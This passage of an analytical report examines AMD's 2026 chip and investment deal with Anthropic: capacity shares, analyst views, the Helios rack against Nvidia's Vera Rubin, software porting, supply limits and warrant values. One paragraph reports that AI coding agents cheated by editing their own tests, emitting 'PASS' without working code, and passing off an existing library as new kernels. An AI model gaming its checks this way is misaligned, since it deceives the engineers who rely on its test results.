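|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Trainium | Up to 5 GW |
| Google | TPU | Up to 5 GW |
| AMD | MI450 | Up to 2 GW |
| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | About 0.3 GW |

Nvidia's chips account for only about 2% of the total in these figures, so Anthropic had arranged to get most of its computing elsewhere before it signed with AMD. That fits poorly with the claim that Anthropic was fleeing Nvidia. By this count, Anthropic also seems unlikely to be one of Nvidia's largest customers.

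But the count leaves out up to 1 gigawatt of additional Nvidia capacity. SiliconANGLE reported on the day of the AMD deal that Anthropic had announced plans a few months earlier to buy it. Including it brings Nvidia's share to about 10%. Anthropic was therefore planning to use more Nvidia chips at the same time as it was adding AMD's.

TMTPost acknowledged some other difficulties with its argument. AMD still had a single-digit share of the data center GPU market, and Nvidia had delivered its new Vera processors to Anthropic in June. TMTPost also called the MI450 a "PPT chip", meaning it existed mainly in PowerPoint slides.

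The deal was also small for a company of Nvidia's size. Even if Anthropic would otherwise have spent the whole $27.2 billion on Nvidia's products, the lost sales, spread over several years, would have totaled less than 25% of the revenue Nvidia later reported for the three months to October.

### What did AMD gain?

Other journalists and analysts focused on AMD. In a story carried by Asharq Al-Awsat, the French news agency AFP treated the deal as a sign of AMD's ambition to compete with Nvidia in high-performance AI chips. Jacob Bourne, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, told Reuters that each new customer made AMD more credible "as the number-two to Nvidia" and supported "slow, steady share gains".

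The Wall Street Journal's headline, *AMD and Anthropic Sign Major Chips-and-Investment Deal*, names AMD first and doesn't mention Nvidia. The Journal labeled the story "Exclusive" because it had the news first. Byoviral's *AMD and Anthropic Sign Major Chips-and-Investment Deal* (2026), an automated-looking summary of the coverage, turned this into an "exclusive" deal between the companies. The companies did not announce an exclusive contract, which would have been very good for AMD and bad for Nvidia.

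Morningstar's analysts called the partnership "a clear net positive" and were pleased that AMD had a third leading AI customer, after OpenAI and Meta. But they kept their estimate of AMD's fair value at $450 a share because the deal fit within their existing forecast for GPU and rack shipments.

They also saw reasons for investors' muted response. Anthropic's deal was for 2 gigawatts, compared with 6 gigawatts in each of AMD's deals with OpenAI and Meta, and AMD was again giving a customer something in return for its business. Morningstar preferred the $5 billion investment to the warrants in those earlier deals, which could dilute existing shareholders by adding new AMD shares.

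Barclays analyst Tom O'Malley similarly concluded from the absence of warrants that, with chips in such short supply, sellers no longer needed to give away shares to win large customers, according to TMTPost. This is plausible, but AMD still agreed to invest up to $5 billion, so it hadn't stopped offering inducements altogether.

Morningstar considered AMD's shares "modestly overvalued" after they had more than doubled in 2026, and thought investors were a little too optimistic about its AI GPUs and server processors. At midday on 22 July, the shares traded about 24% above Morningstar's estimate of their value. The firm kept its uncertainty rating for AMD at "Very High" because the AI market was changing so quickly.

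Most analysts were more enthusiastic. Of the 45 that Barchart counted, 37 recommended buying AMD's shares and eight recommended holding them. Their average price target was $548.71, about 5% above the price at the time. TMTPost reported that Futurum, a technology research firm, raised its target to $800 on 25 July and expected AMD to sell $38 billion of GPUs the following year.

The gap between $450 and $800 is too wide to be explained by one contract. Analysts disagreed about how many accelerators AMD would sell to all its customers and how profitable those sales would be. The terms of the Anthropic deal couldn't settle that, partly because the companies had announced no minimum. Vinh's $27.2 billion estimate assumes that Anthropic takes the full amount in the deal. If Anthropic stopped after the first gigawatt, AMD would receive $13.6 billion on the same assumptions.

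### Would it relieve Anthropic's shortage?

Reuters also reported that the chips would give Anthropic "much-needed AI computing capacity". Anthropic had been trying to overcome shortages for months. It had rented all of Colossus 1 in May, and in July it was in talks to lease computing power from Meta for up to $10 billion over two years.

TMTPost attributed Anthropic's need for so much computing to its rapid growth. It cited a FutureSearch estimate that Anthropic's annualized revenue (current revenue projected over a full year) had grown more than fivefold in less than six months, from $9 billion in December 2025 to $47 billion in mid-May 2026. In AMD's announcement, Tom Brown likewise described computing as central to "meeting demand from our customers".

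Anthropic had rented Colossus 1, which runs on Nvidia processors, only two months before the AMD announcement. A company determined to get away from Nvidia probably wouldn't have done that. A shortage of computing explains both deals more easily, because a company that needed more would take chips from both Nvidia and AMD.

However, the AMD deal could not ease the shortage in July 2026. The first racks weren't due until the first half of 2027, and the companies hadn't yet decided where all of them would go. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said the two companies were working together to find data centers for the chips, Tolomia reported. She added that customers have to plan such purchases "12, 18, 24 months in advance".

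Anthropic was therefore betting that it would still be short of computing power a year or more later. Its growth made that a reasonable bet, but if demand slowed, it might want fewer AMD chips than the headline figure.

### Was it just another supplier?

Some writers considered the deal unremarkable. SiliconANGLE wrote that Anthropic, Meta and other large AI companies were buying from several suppliers to avoid bottlenecks. The Next Web described Anthropic's approach as "genuinely multi-vendor" and noted that it also had Nvidia GPUs through CoreWeave, a neocloud. 赵 thought that more suppliers would give Anthropic more bargaining power, a choice of technologies and protection if any one supplier failed.

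The companies' statement supports this interpretation. Brown said that having different kinds of hardware "lets us map the right workloads to the right hardware", which implies that Anthropic would keep using all of them. But an executive unhappy with Nvidia would have had good reason not to say so in a press release, since Anthropic still needed Nvidia's chips.

赵's account of Anthropic's suppliers was inaccurate. It left out Amazon, one of the two largest by TMTPost's count, and included Samsung, although Anthropic had reportedly held only preliminary talks with Samsung about a chip. These details matter because much of the coverage assumed that a company adding a supplier must be reducing its dependence on Nvidia.

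Anthropic depended far more on Google and Amazon than on Nvidia. With the planned gigawatt from Nvidia added to TMTPost's figures, Google and Amazon accounted for about 88% of Anthropic's arranged capacity before the AMD deal and 75% after it, while Nvidia's share fell from about 12% to 10%. The deal therefore reduced Anthropic's reliance on the two cloud companies more than its reliance on Nvidia, though the capacity figures are maximums and the actual shares could be quite different.

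TMTPost suggested that Anthropic might want that because AMD, unlike Google and Amazon, doesn't run a cloud service or compete with Anthropic for customers. This is speculation, but it fits the numbers better than the idea that Anthropic is trying to escape Nvidia.

### Did AMD's money make the sale?

Reuters described the agreement as the latest "so-called circular deal", in which a chipmaker invests in an AI company that is also one of its largest customers. It cited Nvidia's talks to invest $30 billion in OpenAI as another example. The Next Web said AMD was following the strategy of Nvidia, which had invested $2 billion in the neocloud Nebius and bought stakes in other companies to secure demand for its hardware.

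TMTPost saw the $5 billion as partly a strategic investment and partly a subsidy for an early user of a new platform. AMD cared more about making sure someone would install the MI450 on a large scale than about making a profit on Anthropic's shares. The reported milestones are consistent with this, and the talks about a lease guarantee suggest AMD was willing to take on some of Anthropic's risk to get the business.

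But Anthropic could have afforded the chips without AMD's help. It had raised $65 billion from investors in May, 13 times the maximum AMD promised to invest. AMD's investment would cover less than a fifth of the $27.2 billion Vinh expected AMD to receive. The investment may have made AMD's offer more attractive than a competitor's, but it's hard to believe Anthropic wanted 2 gigawatts of chips mainly to get that money.

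The Next Web wrote that AMD was investing to guarantee that its chips, rather than Nvidia's, would run a meaningful share of the leading AI models. The announced terms do not prevent Anthropic from buying as many Nvidia chips as it likes.

Worries about circular financing soon hit both chipmakers. On Monday 27 July, Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 financial crisis, disclosed that he had increased his bets against semiconductor stocks. He criticized the circular financing of AI infrastructure, a broader dispute than this deal. AMD's shares fell 5.17% that day and Nvidia's fell 4.99%, TMTPost reported. The cost of insuring Nvidia's debt against default rose by the most in one day since the insurance contract began trading actively.

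On the same day, the investment firms Wedbush and Mizuho raised their price targets for AMD, and Wedbush gave the Anthropic deal as its main reason. Investors sold both AMD and Nvidia shares, because both companies' sales depended on AI developers continuing to find money for more chips. If they had been worried mainly about Nvidia losing customers to AMD, they would have had a reason to sell Nvidia and buy AMD.

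## Can AMD's systems do the work that Nvidia's do?

The July forecasts for AMD depended on customers being able to run the same AI models on its Helios racks as on Nvidia's racks. Judging by specifications, they can, because Helios roughly matches Nvidia's Vera Rubin on most measures and has 50% more memory. But AMD's software is less mature than its hardware, and Helios deliveries were only starting to pick up in November 2026.

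### The two racks on paper

Nvidia's and AMD's racks each hold 72 accelerators. Nvidia calls its rack the Vera Rubin NVL72, after its Vera processor and Rubin accelerator. AMD's rack has 18 trays, each with four MI455X accelerators and one EPYC processor, according to *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026), a technical review for SemiAnalysis. The table combines the review's figures with those from Tom's Hardware and StorageReview, which covers data center equipment.

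| | Helios | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators per rack | 72 | 72 |
| Memory per accelerator | 432 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory per rack | 31.1 TB | 20.7 TB |
| Memory speed per accelerator | 23.3 TB/s | 22 TB/s |
| 8-bit arithmetic per accelerator | 20 petaflops | 17.5 petaflops |
| Link to the rest of the rack, per accelerator | 3.6 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s |
| Network link out of the rack, per accelerator | Up to 2.4 Tbit/s | 1.6 Tbit/s |

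Memory size determines how many accelerators a model needs, because they have to hold the model's weights and a cache of intermediate results for every conversation in progress. A trillion weights stored in four bits (half a byte) each would take up 500 GB, so a model of that size would fit on two accelerators of either make. Two MI455Xs would have 364 GB left for caches, and two Rubins would have 76 GB. If memory were the only limit, the AMD pair could handle nearly five times as many conversations at once.

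AMD's advantage falls to about 50% when a company spreads the model over a whole rack, because the weights then fill only a small part of the memory. In training, extra memory lets engineers split a model into fewer pieces, which reduces the traffic between chips.

AMD leads by only 6% on memory speed. Memory speed limits how quickly a model can generate an answer, but it matters less in training, where the chip uses each weight on many tokens at a time.

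Arithmetic speed matters most in training and when a model reads a long prompt. The MI455X's theoretical peak speed is about 14% higher than Rubin's with 8-bit numbers. AMD claims a 26% lead with 16-bit numbers, which are more precise and common in training.

AMD claims a lead of up to 15% with 4-bit numbers, which companies increasingly use to serve models, but it is comparing two different formats. In both, small groups of numbers share a scaling factor. AMD's figure is for MXFP4, which uses groups of 32. Nvidia's NVFP4 is more accurate because it uses groups of 16 and a finer scaling factor. AMD also chose Nvidia's "dense" figure, which assumes the chip does every multiplication without shortcuts. TechRadar's *AMD's Helios beats Nvidia on memory at rack level and on compute* points out that Nvidia leads on the figures it publishes for a whole rack.

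Power is the hardest specification to compare. AMD's launch announcement gives a figure for tokens per dollar but none for tokens per watt or the power a Helios rack draws. This gap is important for Anthropic because its order is measured in gigawatts. If a Helios rack did 10% more work than a Vera Rubin rack but drew 20% more power, a gigawatt of Helios racks would do about 8% less work than a gigawatt of Vera Rubin racks.

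### Why the links between chips matter

The links between chips were a major weakness of AMD's earlier accelerators. From the MI300X to the MI355X, AMD connected accelerators in groups of eight, with a direct link between each pair. A model that needed more than eight had to send data over the ordinary data center network, which is much slower. The gap remains in Helios, where the links inside the rack carry nine times as much data per accelerator as two network cards do.

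The limit of eight became a bigger problem as AI companies adopted a design called mixture of experts. These models contain hundreds of small sub-networks, or experts, and send each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that many companies use for testing, has 256 experts. Spreading them across 64 accelerators instead of eight reduces the number each chip has to hold from 32 to four, which leaves more memory for conversations and lets the chip process more tokens per expert at once. But each token then has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back many times.

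If the links are slow, that travel time can cancel out the gain. Nvidia's previous generation already had 72-accelerator racks. The company reported that spreading the experts more widely raised output per accelerator by up to 2.28 times on one DeepSeek model. StorageReview wrote that for two generations, Nvidia's links were the only way to get top performance from such models.

Helios connects all 72 accelerators through 12 Broadcom switches, so data can travel between any two chips in a single hop, according to *AMD's Instinct MI455X* (Cozma, Nockert and Nintonito, 2026). This should help with training too, because engineers who split a model among chips can keep the heaviest traffic inside the rack.

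AMD's lead in the network between racks is less certain. The 2.4 terabits per second in the table requires three network cards per accelerator. Shan and colleagues expect most buyers to install two, which would give Helios the same 1.6 terabits per second as Vera Rubin.

### Does Helios give 30% more for the money?

At its launch event on 23 July, AMD said Helios delivered up to 30% more inference tokens per dollar than its leading competitor. A footnote in the launch announcement, *AAI 2026* (2026), identifies that competitor as Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72. The comparison used Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model, with 32,000-token prompts and 8,000-token answers. AMD estimated each system's token output at three levels of responsiveness and compared it with projected hourly prices for the accelerators.

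The speeds and prices were therefore estimates, and neither is in the footnote. Tokens per dollar is the number of tokens produced in an hour divided by the hourly price. A 30% lead could come from 30% more speed at the same price, from 17% more speed at a 10% lower price, or from equal speed at a 23% lower price. Futurum Group's *AMD Helios Reaches Parity with Vera Rubin NVL72* notes that AMD's modeling also shows double-digit gains in speed per accelerator, so lower prices probably don't account for the whole claimed lead.

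The workload in AMD's comparison may not be typical either. Shan and colleagues collected about three months of traffic from the coding agents that SemiAnalysis uses, and found a median of 140,000 input tokens and 396 output tokens. The answers in AMD's comparison are about 20 times as long. Claude does a lot of coding-agent work, so Anthropic may not learn much about its own costs from a result for long answers.

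Several results from real machines came out later in the year. Most are from MLPerf, the industry's standard set of AI hardware tests. Companies run the tests on their own systems and submit the results for review.

| Test | Hardware | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's July claim, Kimi K2 Thinking | Helios | Up to 30% more tokens per dollar than Vera Rubin | Estimated speeds, projected prices |
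| MLPerf Inference, September, DeepSeek-R1 | 512 MI355X chips | Highest total output | Measured and submitted |
| MLPerf Inference, September | 72 Rubin chips | 95% faster than Nvidia's GB300 | Measured and submitted |
| AMD's October test, DeepSeek-R1 | MI455X in Helios | Up to 30% more tokens per chip than Vera Rubin | Measured by AMD, not submitted |
| MLPerf Training, November | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Up to twice the speed of Nvidia's previous generation | Measured and submitted |

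AMD won in September with its older chip, and much of its lead came from using a larger system. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that Nvidia tested its GB300 and GB200 chips in groups of 288, so AMD used 78% more chips. Results on other models were mixed. Nvidia's GB300 led on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B, while AMD's system beat the GB200 on Meta's Llama 2 70B.

The October test is the best evidence so far for Helios. AMD measured 21,333 tokens per second per accelerator and compared this with Nvidia's published September result, which works out to about 16,400. But *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios* (Peddie, 2026) cautions that AMD ran the test itself and didn't submit it to MLPerf. The test also used MLPerf's "offline" mode, which measures total output, not how long each user waits.

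Nvidia's September result may already be out of date. Nvidia's software improvements had raised performance by up to 1.6 times since the previous round of tests. A gain that large would take Vera Rubin to about 26,000 tokens per second, well past AMD's figure. However, AMD is still tuning its software too.

SemiAnalysis runs a continuous benchmark, InferenceX, which tracks how new software changes the speed of each chip. Its AMD results in July were for the MI355X, not Helios, so they can't be used to check the claim about Helios. The MI355X had caught up with Nvidia's B200 on a model called MiniMax M3.

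The October result makes AMD's July claim more believable, because it shows that Helios can beat Vera Rubin on at least one large model. But the claim was about cost, and prices are still mostly private. *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse* (Mujtaba, 2026) gives a price of $5 million to $5.5 million per rack, or roughly $73,000 per accelerator. If AMD's 30% speed advantage held up in everyday use, Helios would be cheaper for the same work as long as it cost less than 30% more than Vera Rubin to own and run.

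Nvidia has the stronger public record in training. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Nvidia was the only company with results on every test in November's MLPerf Training round, and that Vera Rubin did more than 10 times as much work per watt as the previous generation in a new test for AI agents. Nvidia published both claims, but the results come from MLPerf submissions. AMD's October test of Helios did not cover training or power.

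### What ties code to Nvidia's chips

Developers usually write a model in PyTorch, which lets them describe each step without programming the chip directly. When the model runs, PyTorch carries out each step by calling a kernel, a small program written for a particular kind of GPU. To serve many users at once, companies add another layer of software, such as the open-source programs vLLM and SGLang, which group requests and manage caches.

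CUDA supplies much of the underlying software for Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has built it up over two decades, and it includes ready-made code for common AI tasks, tools for finding errors and software that lets thousands of chips work together. Companies have written millions of lines of their own code on top of it. Internal Amazon documents described CUDA as a major obstacle to the adoption of Amazon's own chips, according to 鲍's summary of a Business Insider report.

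A company that moves to AMD can keep most of its PyTorch code, because ROCm has its own version of the layer below. The work is in the parts that its engineers wrote specifically for Nvidia:

1. They rewrite any custom kernels for AMD's chips.
2. They replace the code that moves data between accelerators and between racks.
3. They check that the model still gives the right answers.
4. They tune everything until it runs fast enough to be worth the money.

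The last step can take the longest. A kernel cuts a huge multiplication into blocks that fit in the chip's small, fast internal memory. If the blocks are the wrong size or the next block arrives late, the code still works, but it runs slowly because much of the chip sits idle.

AMD's own results show that the same chips can run the same model at very different speeds. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 model, AMD's engineers took less than a month to make it run more than 100 times as fast on the MI355X as it had in their first working version, according to AMD (2026).

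Mistakes can be harder to spot than slow code. Shan and colleagues found an AMD setup that produced fluent but wrong answers and scored zero on a set of school math problems. AMD fixed the cause, an error in one kernel, in June. A milder problem remained in July. The system's score fell from about 94% to 80% when it handled 64 requests at a time, and AMD had declined to prioritize a fix.

Some optimizations that work on their own also fail when engineers combine them. Nvidia's software has had years of use in large systems, while AMD was still adding special cases for particular models.

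The MI455X in Helios uses a different instruction set from the MI355X, so AMD's engineers have to rewrite and retest many kernels, whereas Nvidia's Rubin is very similar to its predecessor. Anthropic's experience with the MI355X will therefore help less than if AMD had kept the same design.

AMD had finally built links fast enough to spread a model's experts widely across Helios, but in late July none of the open-source software that Shan and colleagues examined could do this. AMD's October test suggests that its software had improved by then, although a result from one model doesn't show that the problem is gone.

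These gaps probably matter less to Anthropic than to most customers because it has its own software for serving Claude and doesn't have to wait for vLLM.

AMD executives play down the issue. Andrew Dieckmann, who runs AMD's data center GPU business, said in July that customers hardly mention CUDA anymore because most of them program at a higher level, according to 凤凰网's *NVIDIA最深的护城河要凉！AMD放言：CUDA已不值一提* (2026). That is fair for a customer running a popular model on well-tested software, but somebody still has to write the underlying kernels, and AMD's 100-fold improvement shows how much depends on them.

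### Can Claude write the missing software?

AMD and Anthropic plan to have Claude do much of this work. *How AMD and Anthropic plan to build an AI factory* (Liang, 2026), a commentary in the Taiwanese technology newspaper Digitimes, argues that Nvidia's power has always depended on CUDA as well as on fast chips. AMD's work on software and complete systems, together with its partnership with Anthropic, now threatens that advantage.

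There is already some evidence that AMD's systems can do the work that Nvidia's do. Tom Brown of Anthropic has described using Claude over a weekend to get the company's inference software running on AMD hardware. In November, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had done one such job in about three days, whereas such jobs had previously taken up to 12 months (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*). Claude wrote almost all of the kernels.

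That is a large saving, but the work covered only part of what Anthropic needs. Claude set up one model on AMD's previous accelerator, and only for prompt processing, the stage in which a model reads the user's text. Writing the answer depends more on memory speed and needs different tuning. The saving may also be overstated, because twelve months is the top of the earlier range and Anthropic has an interest in showing what Claude can do.

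Shan and colleagues saw similar progress in their own work. With AI agents, a team of "2.5 engineers" fixed bugs and added support for new models on AMD's chips within a day of release, which they said would have been impossible three to six months earlier. AMD's kernel-writing agent, GEAK, sped up one complete workload on the MI355X by about 22%, but its gain on the kernels for mixture-of-experts models stalled at around 10%.

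Checking the agents' work takes a lot of effort, because they sometimes cheat. AMD's engineers had to stop agents from editing the tests used to check their code, build a detector for programs that simply printed "PASS", and ban agents from presenting an existing AMD library as a new kernel. An agent can try hundreds of versions of a kernel overnight, but the results are useful only if the tests are hard to cheat.

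Agents also need GPUs to run those tests. AMD was short of GPUs in July, with less than a tenth of Nvidia's stable computing capacity for internal development. Its managers had recently taken machines from the vLLM team, which set back that team's testing. If each engineer directs dozens of agents, a shortage of test machines could hold AMD back more than a shortage of programmers.

Nvidia can use the same tools. Ankit Patel, a vice president at Nvidia, said the company uses coding agents to speed up CUDA's development and test it on a larger scale, 鲍 reports. Nvidia might benefit more than AMD because it has more machines for testing. AMD has the advantage that its compiler and most of its kernels are open source, so outsiders' coding agents can read and change them.

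Agents can help Nvidia make its chips faster, but they also make it easier for customers to leave CUDA. If moving a model to AMD takes days instead of months, customers much smaller than Anthropic might consider it, and Nvidia would have to rely more on its chips' performance and price.

This could take longer to reach ordinary businesses. In GamesBeat's *AMD answers Nvidia’s Vera Rubin with AMD Helios AI platform*, an analyst doubts whether companies outside the AI industry will choose anything but Nvidia, because they find these systems hard to deploy. A bank that uses Claude to rewrite its kernels still needs someone who can check the result.

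### When will the racks arrive?

AMD was only starting to deliver Helios in large numbers in late 2026. *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported in July that shipments would begin in the coming months. OpenAI expected to bring its first racks online in the fourth quarter and add more throughout 2027, while Meta was still testing its workloads.

The Next Web's *AMD’s Helios puts 72 GPUs and 31 terabytes of HBM4* gives a slower schedule, with engineering samples in the second half of 2026 and mass production in the second quarter of 2027. The two accounts may differ partly because "production" means different things in each. AMD could be making finished racks in July and still need most of a year to reach mass production.

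Shan and colleagues had heard from suppliers that the racks were hard to build. Helios has 1,728 cables running to its switches, any of which could fail. The signals from AMD's chips also weaken so much on the way that up to 85% of the links need a retimer, a small chip that cleans up the signal and passes it on. That adds more than 550 retimers per rack, which add cost, draw power and need adjusting during assembly.

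Nvidia had similar cable problems with its previous racks and switched to a cableless tray for Vera Rubin. It announced the change too late for AMD to follow. Shan and colleagues expected Vera Rubin to reach large-scale use first, even though Nvidia also had delays.

The news was better by November. On AMD's third-quarter results call, Lisa Su said she expected Helios deployments to increase markedly in the fourth quarter. According to the headline of 新浪网's *AMD苏姿丰：Helios机架已落地五大AI巨头 第四季度将启动交付放量* (2026), racks were already installed at five major AI companies. Supermicro, which builds servers for many customers, began shipping Helios systems in early November, according to Peddie.

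AMD doesn't publish the number of racks it ships, so a company with a single test rack could count as one of the five. Anthropic's first gigawatt could require around 4,000 racks. The first are due by the middle of 2027, when OpenAI and others also expect many more of their own.

### The same factories and memory

A second supplier protects a buyer from problems that affect only the first, such as a faulty design or a decision to prioritize other customers. It helps much less when both suppliers are waiting for the same parts.

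AMD and Nvidia both rely on TSMC, but they don't compete for all the same production lines. TSMC makes the main computing chips for AMD's MI455X with its newest 2-nanometer process and those for Nvidia's Rubin with the older 3-nanometer one, so a shortage on one line might not affect the other company. Both accelerators still need TSMC's advanced packaging, which joins the computing chips to their memory.

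Memory could be a tighter limit. Both accelerators use HBM4, a new kind of fast memory made in stacks, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it at scale. The MI455X needs 12 stacks and Rubin needs eight. Each rack holds 72 accelerators, so a Helios rack uses 864 stacks and a Vera Rubin rack uses 576. The memory in two Helios racks would be enough for three Vera Rubin racks. If HBM4 were the only part in short supply, making more Helios racks would reduce the total number of accelerators available.

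AMD has some protection because it can use slower memory. Nvidia runs each HBM4 connection about 40% faster than AMD does to make up for having fewer stacks, and memory makers struggled at first to meet Nvidia's requirements. Parts too slow for Nvidia may still be fast enough for AMD's MI455X.

Memory shortages have already affected AMD's plans. It dropped a second, slower pool of memory planned for each accelerator, a decision Shan and colleagues blame on tight supply. On 12 November it also announced the MI450X, a version of the accelerator with eight memory stacks and 288 GB, the same amount as Rubin. ServerNews' *AMD представила ускорители Instinct MI450X с уменьшенным объёмом памяти* (2026) reports that the MI450X keeps the MI455X's total memory speed.

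The new version would let AMD build three accelerators with the memory it now needs for two. But each stack would have to run 50% faster than in the MI455X, and slightly faster than in Rubin. AMD would then be competing with Nvidia for the fastest memory, and would give up the extra capacity that is its clearest advantage on paper.

Helios also depends on Broadcom, which supplies its retimers and is the only company selling a switch that meets AMD's needs. Nvidia designs its own switches. Broadcom also helps Google make TPUs, so problems at Broadcom could delay both Anthropic's AMD racks and its TPUs while leaving Nvidia's deliveries largely unaffected.

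## Did AMD win its large customers or pay for them?

Famous customers are good evidence for AMD's product only if they would have bought it without added incentives. Between October 2025 and July 2026, AMD announced large AI agreements with OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic. It promised its own shares to OpenAI and Meta, and promised to invest in Anthropic. It disclosed no such offer to Microsoft.

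### The four agreements

OpenAI came first, with a plan to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD accelerators over several generations. Meta signed a very similar agreement in February 2026. AMD (2026) announced that Meta's first gigawatt will use a custom MI450 adapted to Meta's models. Microsoft's racks are for inference on Azure, and AMD didn't disclose their price or how many gigawatts they will total.

| | OpenAI | Meta | Microsoft | Anthropic |
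|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 6 October 2025 | 24 February 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 22 July 2026 |
| Size | 6 GW | Up to 6 GW | Not disclosed | Up to 2 GW |
| Binding purchase | First gigawatt | First gigawatt | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| First deliveries | Second half of 2026 | Second half of 2026 | Second half of 2026 | First half of 2027 |
| What AMD offered | Up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each | Up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each | Nothing disclosed | Up to $5 billion in cash, for Anthropic shares |
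| Conditions | Purchases, AMD's share price, technical and commercial terms | Purchases, AMD's share price, technical and commercial terms | Not disclosed | Deployment milestones, according to Reuters |

OpenAI is bound to buy only the first gigawatt of its 6-gigawatt agreement, according to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to the US securities regulator. Meta made the same commitment in its own 6-gigawatt agreement, according to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2026). AMD has disclosed binding commitments for 2 of the 14 gigawatts covered by its agreements with OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic.

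Even those two gigawatts don't seem to be in the $222 million of long-term contracted revenue that AMD reported for June.

Adding Microsoft's order to the total would risk the double counting that Morningstar suspected. AMD's wording supports that suspicion, since the Azure racks are for "Microsoft, its AI customers and Azure AI services".

The orders could overlap because OpenAI can meet its purchase targets through approved third parties as well as by buying chips itself. AMD hasn't named those third parties, but if Microsoft is one, OpenAI could earn AMD shares for racks that Microsoft paid for. Oracle, another cloud company that rents computing to AI developers, has ordered 50,000 chips, which could also count toward OpenAI's targets if Oracle is an approved buyer.

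### How a one-cent warrant works

OpenAI's warrant lets it buy up to 160 million AMD shares for $0.01 each, or $1.6 million for all of them. The shares are practically free, but OpenAI has to earn them in batches, called tranches, and each tranche has several conditions:

1. OpenAI, or an approved company buying for it, has to purchase enough chips. The first tranche vests, meaning OpenAI has earned it, after AMD delivers the first gigawatt. The full 160 million shares require purchases of 6 gigawatts.
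2. AMD's share price has to reach a target, which rises to $600 for the final tranche.
3. OpenAI has to meet further technical and commercial conditions before it can collect the shares.
4. It has to do all this by 5 October 2030, when any shares it hasn't earned are lost.

AMD has not disclosed how many shares are in each tranche or what the lower price targets are. Meta's warrant is nearly identical, except that its first tranche vests when AMD ships the first gigawatt and the warrant runs until February 2031.

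Suppose a tranche contains 20 million shares and AMD's stock trades at $500. OpenAI could pay $200,000 and receive shares worth $10 billion. It could also pay no cash by giving up 400 of the shares and taking the other 19,999,600. Within some limits, it could then sell the shares and spend the money on anything, including more AMD chips.

AMD issues new shares instead of paying cash, so its existing shareholders bear the cost by each owning a smaller part of the company. AMD's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026) lists about 1.63 billion shares outstanding at the end of January, and each warrant equals just under 10% of that number. If OpenAI and Meta both earned all the shares in their warrants, an investor who had owned 1% of AMD would own about 0.84%.

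That investor could still gain. The two warrants together would increase the number of shares by almost 20%, so the contracts would have to raise AMD's total value by more than that. Jean Hu, AMD's chief financial officer, said she expected the Meta deal to increase adjusted earnings per share.

Analysts mostly agreed that shareholders were getting a good bargain. Morningstar wrote in *AMD and OpenAI partnership* that it was "not alarmed by the warrants" and raised its estimate of AMD's fair value from $155 to $210 a share. It also doubled its forecasts for AMD's AI GPU revenue in 2027 and beyond, though it doubted that AMD would displace Nvidia. After the Meta deal, Morningstar raised its estimate again, from $270 to $300, with the expected dilution offsetting part of the gain.

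There is little doubt that AMD paid for at least some of its business with OpenAI. The text of OpenAI's warrant for AMD shares describes it as "a material inducement" to sign the supply agreement and an incentive to make substantial purchases. The two companies also agreed to treat the warrant as a sales discount for US tax purposes.

### What the warrants are worth

The size of the discount depends on AMD's share price. The table shows the value of one full warrant at three share prices, divided evenly across six gigawatts. The even split is an assumption because the real schedule is private.

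| AMD share price | Value of 160 million shares | Value per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| $164.67 (close on 3 October 2025) | $26.3 billion | $4.4 billion |
| $544.43 (close on 21 July 2026) | $87.1 billion | $14.5 billion |
| $600 (target for the final tranche) | $96.0 billion | $16.0 billion |

The October price, the last before AMD announced the deal, comes from MediaPost's *OpenAI Strikes Chip Deal With AMD, Options A 10% Stake*. The first two rows overstate what OpenAI could have collected, because the final tranche would not have vested at either price.

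At the July price, the warrants for OpenAI and Meta would be worth about $174 billion together if both companies earned all their shares, or $14.5 billion for each gigawatt of chips they bought. That is slightly more than the chips themselves would cost under KeyBanc's estimate of $27.2 billion for Anthropic's 2 gigawatts, which works out to $13.6 billion per gigawatt. At the reported price of $5 million to $5.5 million per rack, a gigawatt of roughly 4,170 racks would cost about $21 billion to $23 billion, and the shares would still be worth about two thirds of that.

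AMD didn't plan to give such a large discount. When it signed with OpenAI, its share price had to rise to more than 3.6 times its level at the time before the final tranche could vest. The discount grew so large because the shares more than tripled in nine months, which also made AMD's other shareholders much richer.

But the current share price is what matters to a customer deciding whether to buy another gigawatt of chips. At July's price, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to keep buying from AMD even if its engineers preferred Nvidia's chips.

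### Why the Anthropic deal runs the other way

In the Anthropic deal, AMD receives shares in its customer instead of giving away its own, as Tom's Hardware noted. The deal therefore doesn't dilute AMD's shareholders, and AMD could sell the Anthropic shares later.

The investment is also much smaller relative to the sale. Reuters reported that the sale was worth "tens of billions" of dollars, which could mean as little as $20 billion. A high estimate would be $50 billion, slightly more than the $42 billion to $46 billion that 2 gigawatts of racks would cost at the reported rack price.

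| Value of the full 2 gigawatts | $5 billion as a share of it |
|---|---|
| $20 billion | 25% |
| $27.2 billion (KeyBanc) | 18% |
| $35 billion | 14% |
| $50 billion | 10% |

If Anthropic stopped after the first gigawatt, these percentages would double, unless the reported milestones also reduced what AMD had to invest.

AMD gets Anthropic shares for its money, so its investment discounts the chips only by the amount it overpays for those shares, even if the investment equals 25% of the chips' price. If AMD paid $5 billion for shares worth $4.5 billion, Anthropic would gain $500 million, or 1% to 2.5% of the price of the chips. There is no sign that AMD would overpay even that much in the November share sale, where it was due to pay the public offering price like the other buyers. By contrast, AMD promised its own shares to OpenAI and Meta at a cent each, so almost the entire value of those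 shares is a discount.

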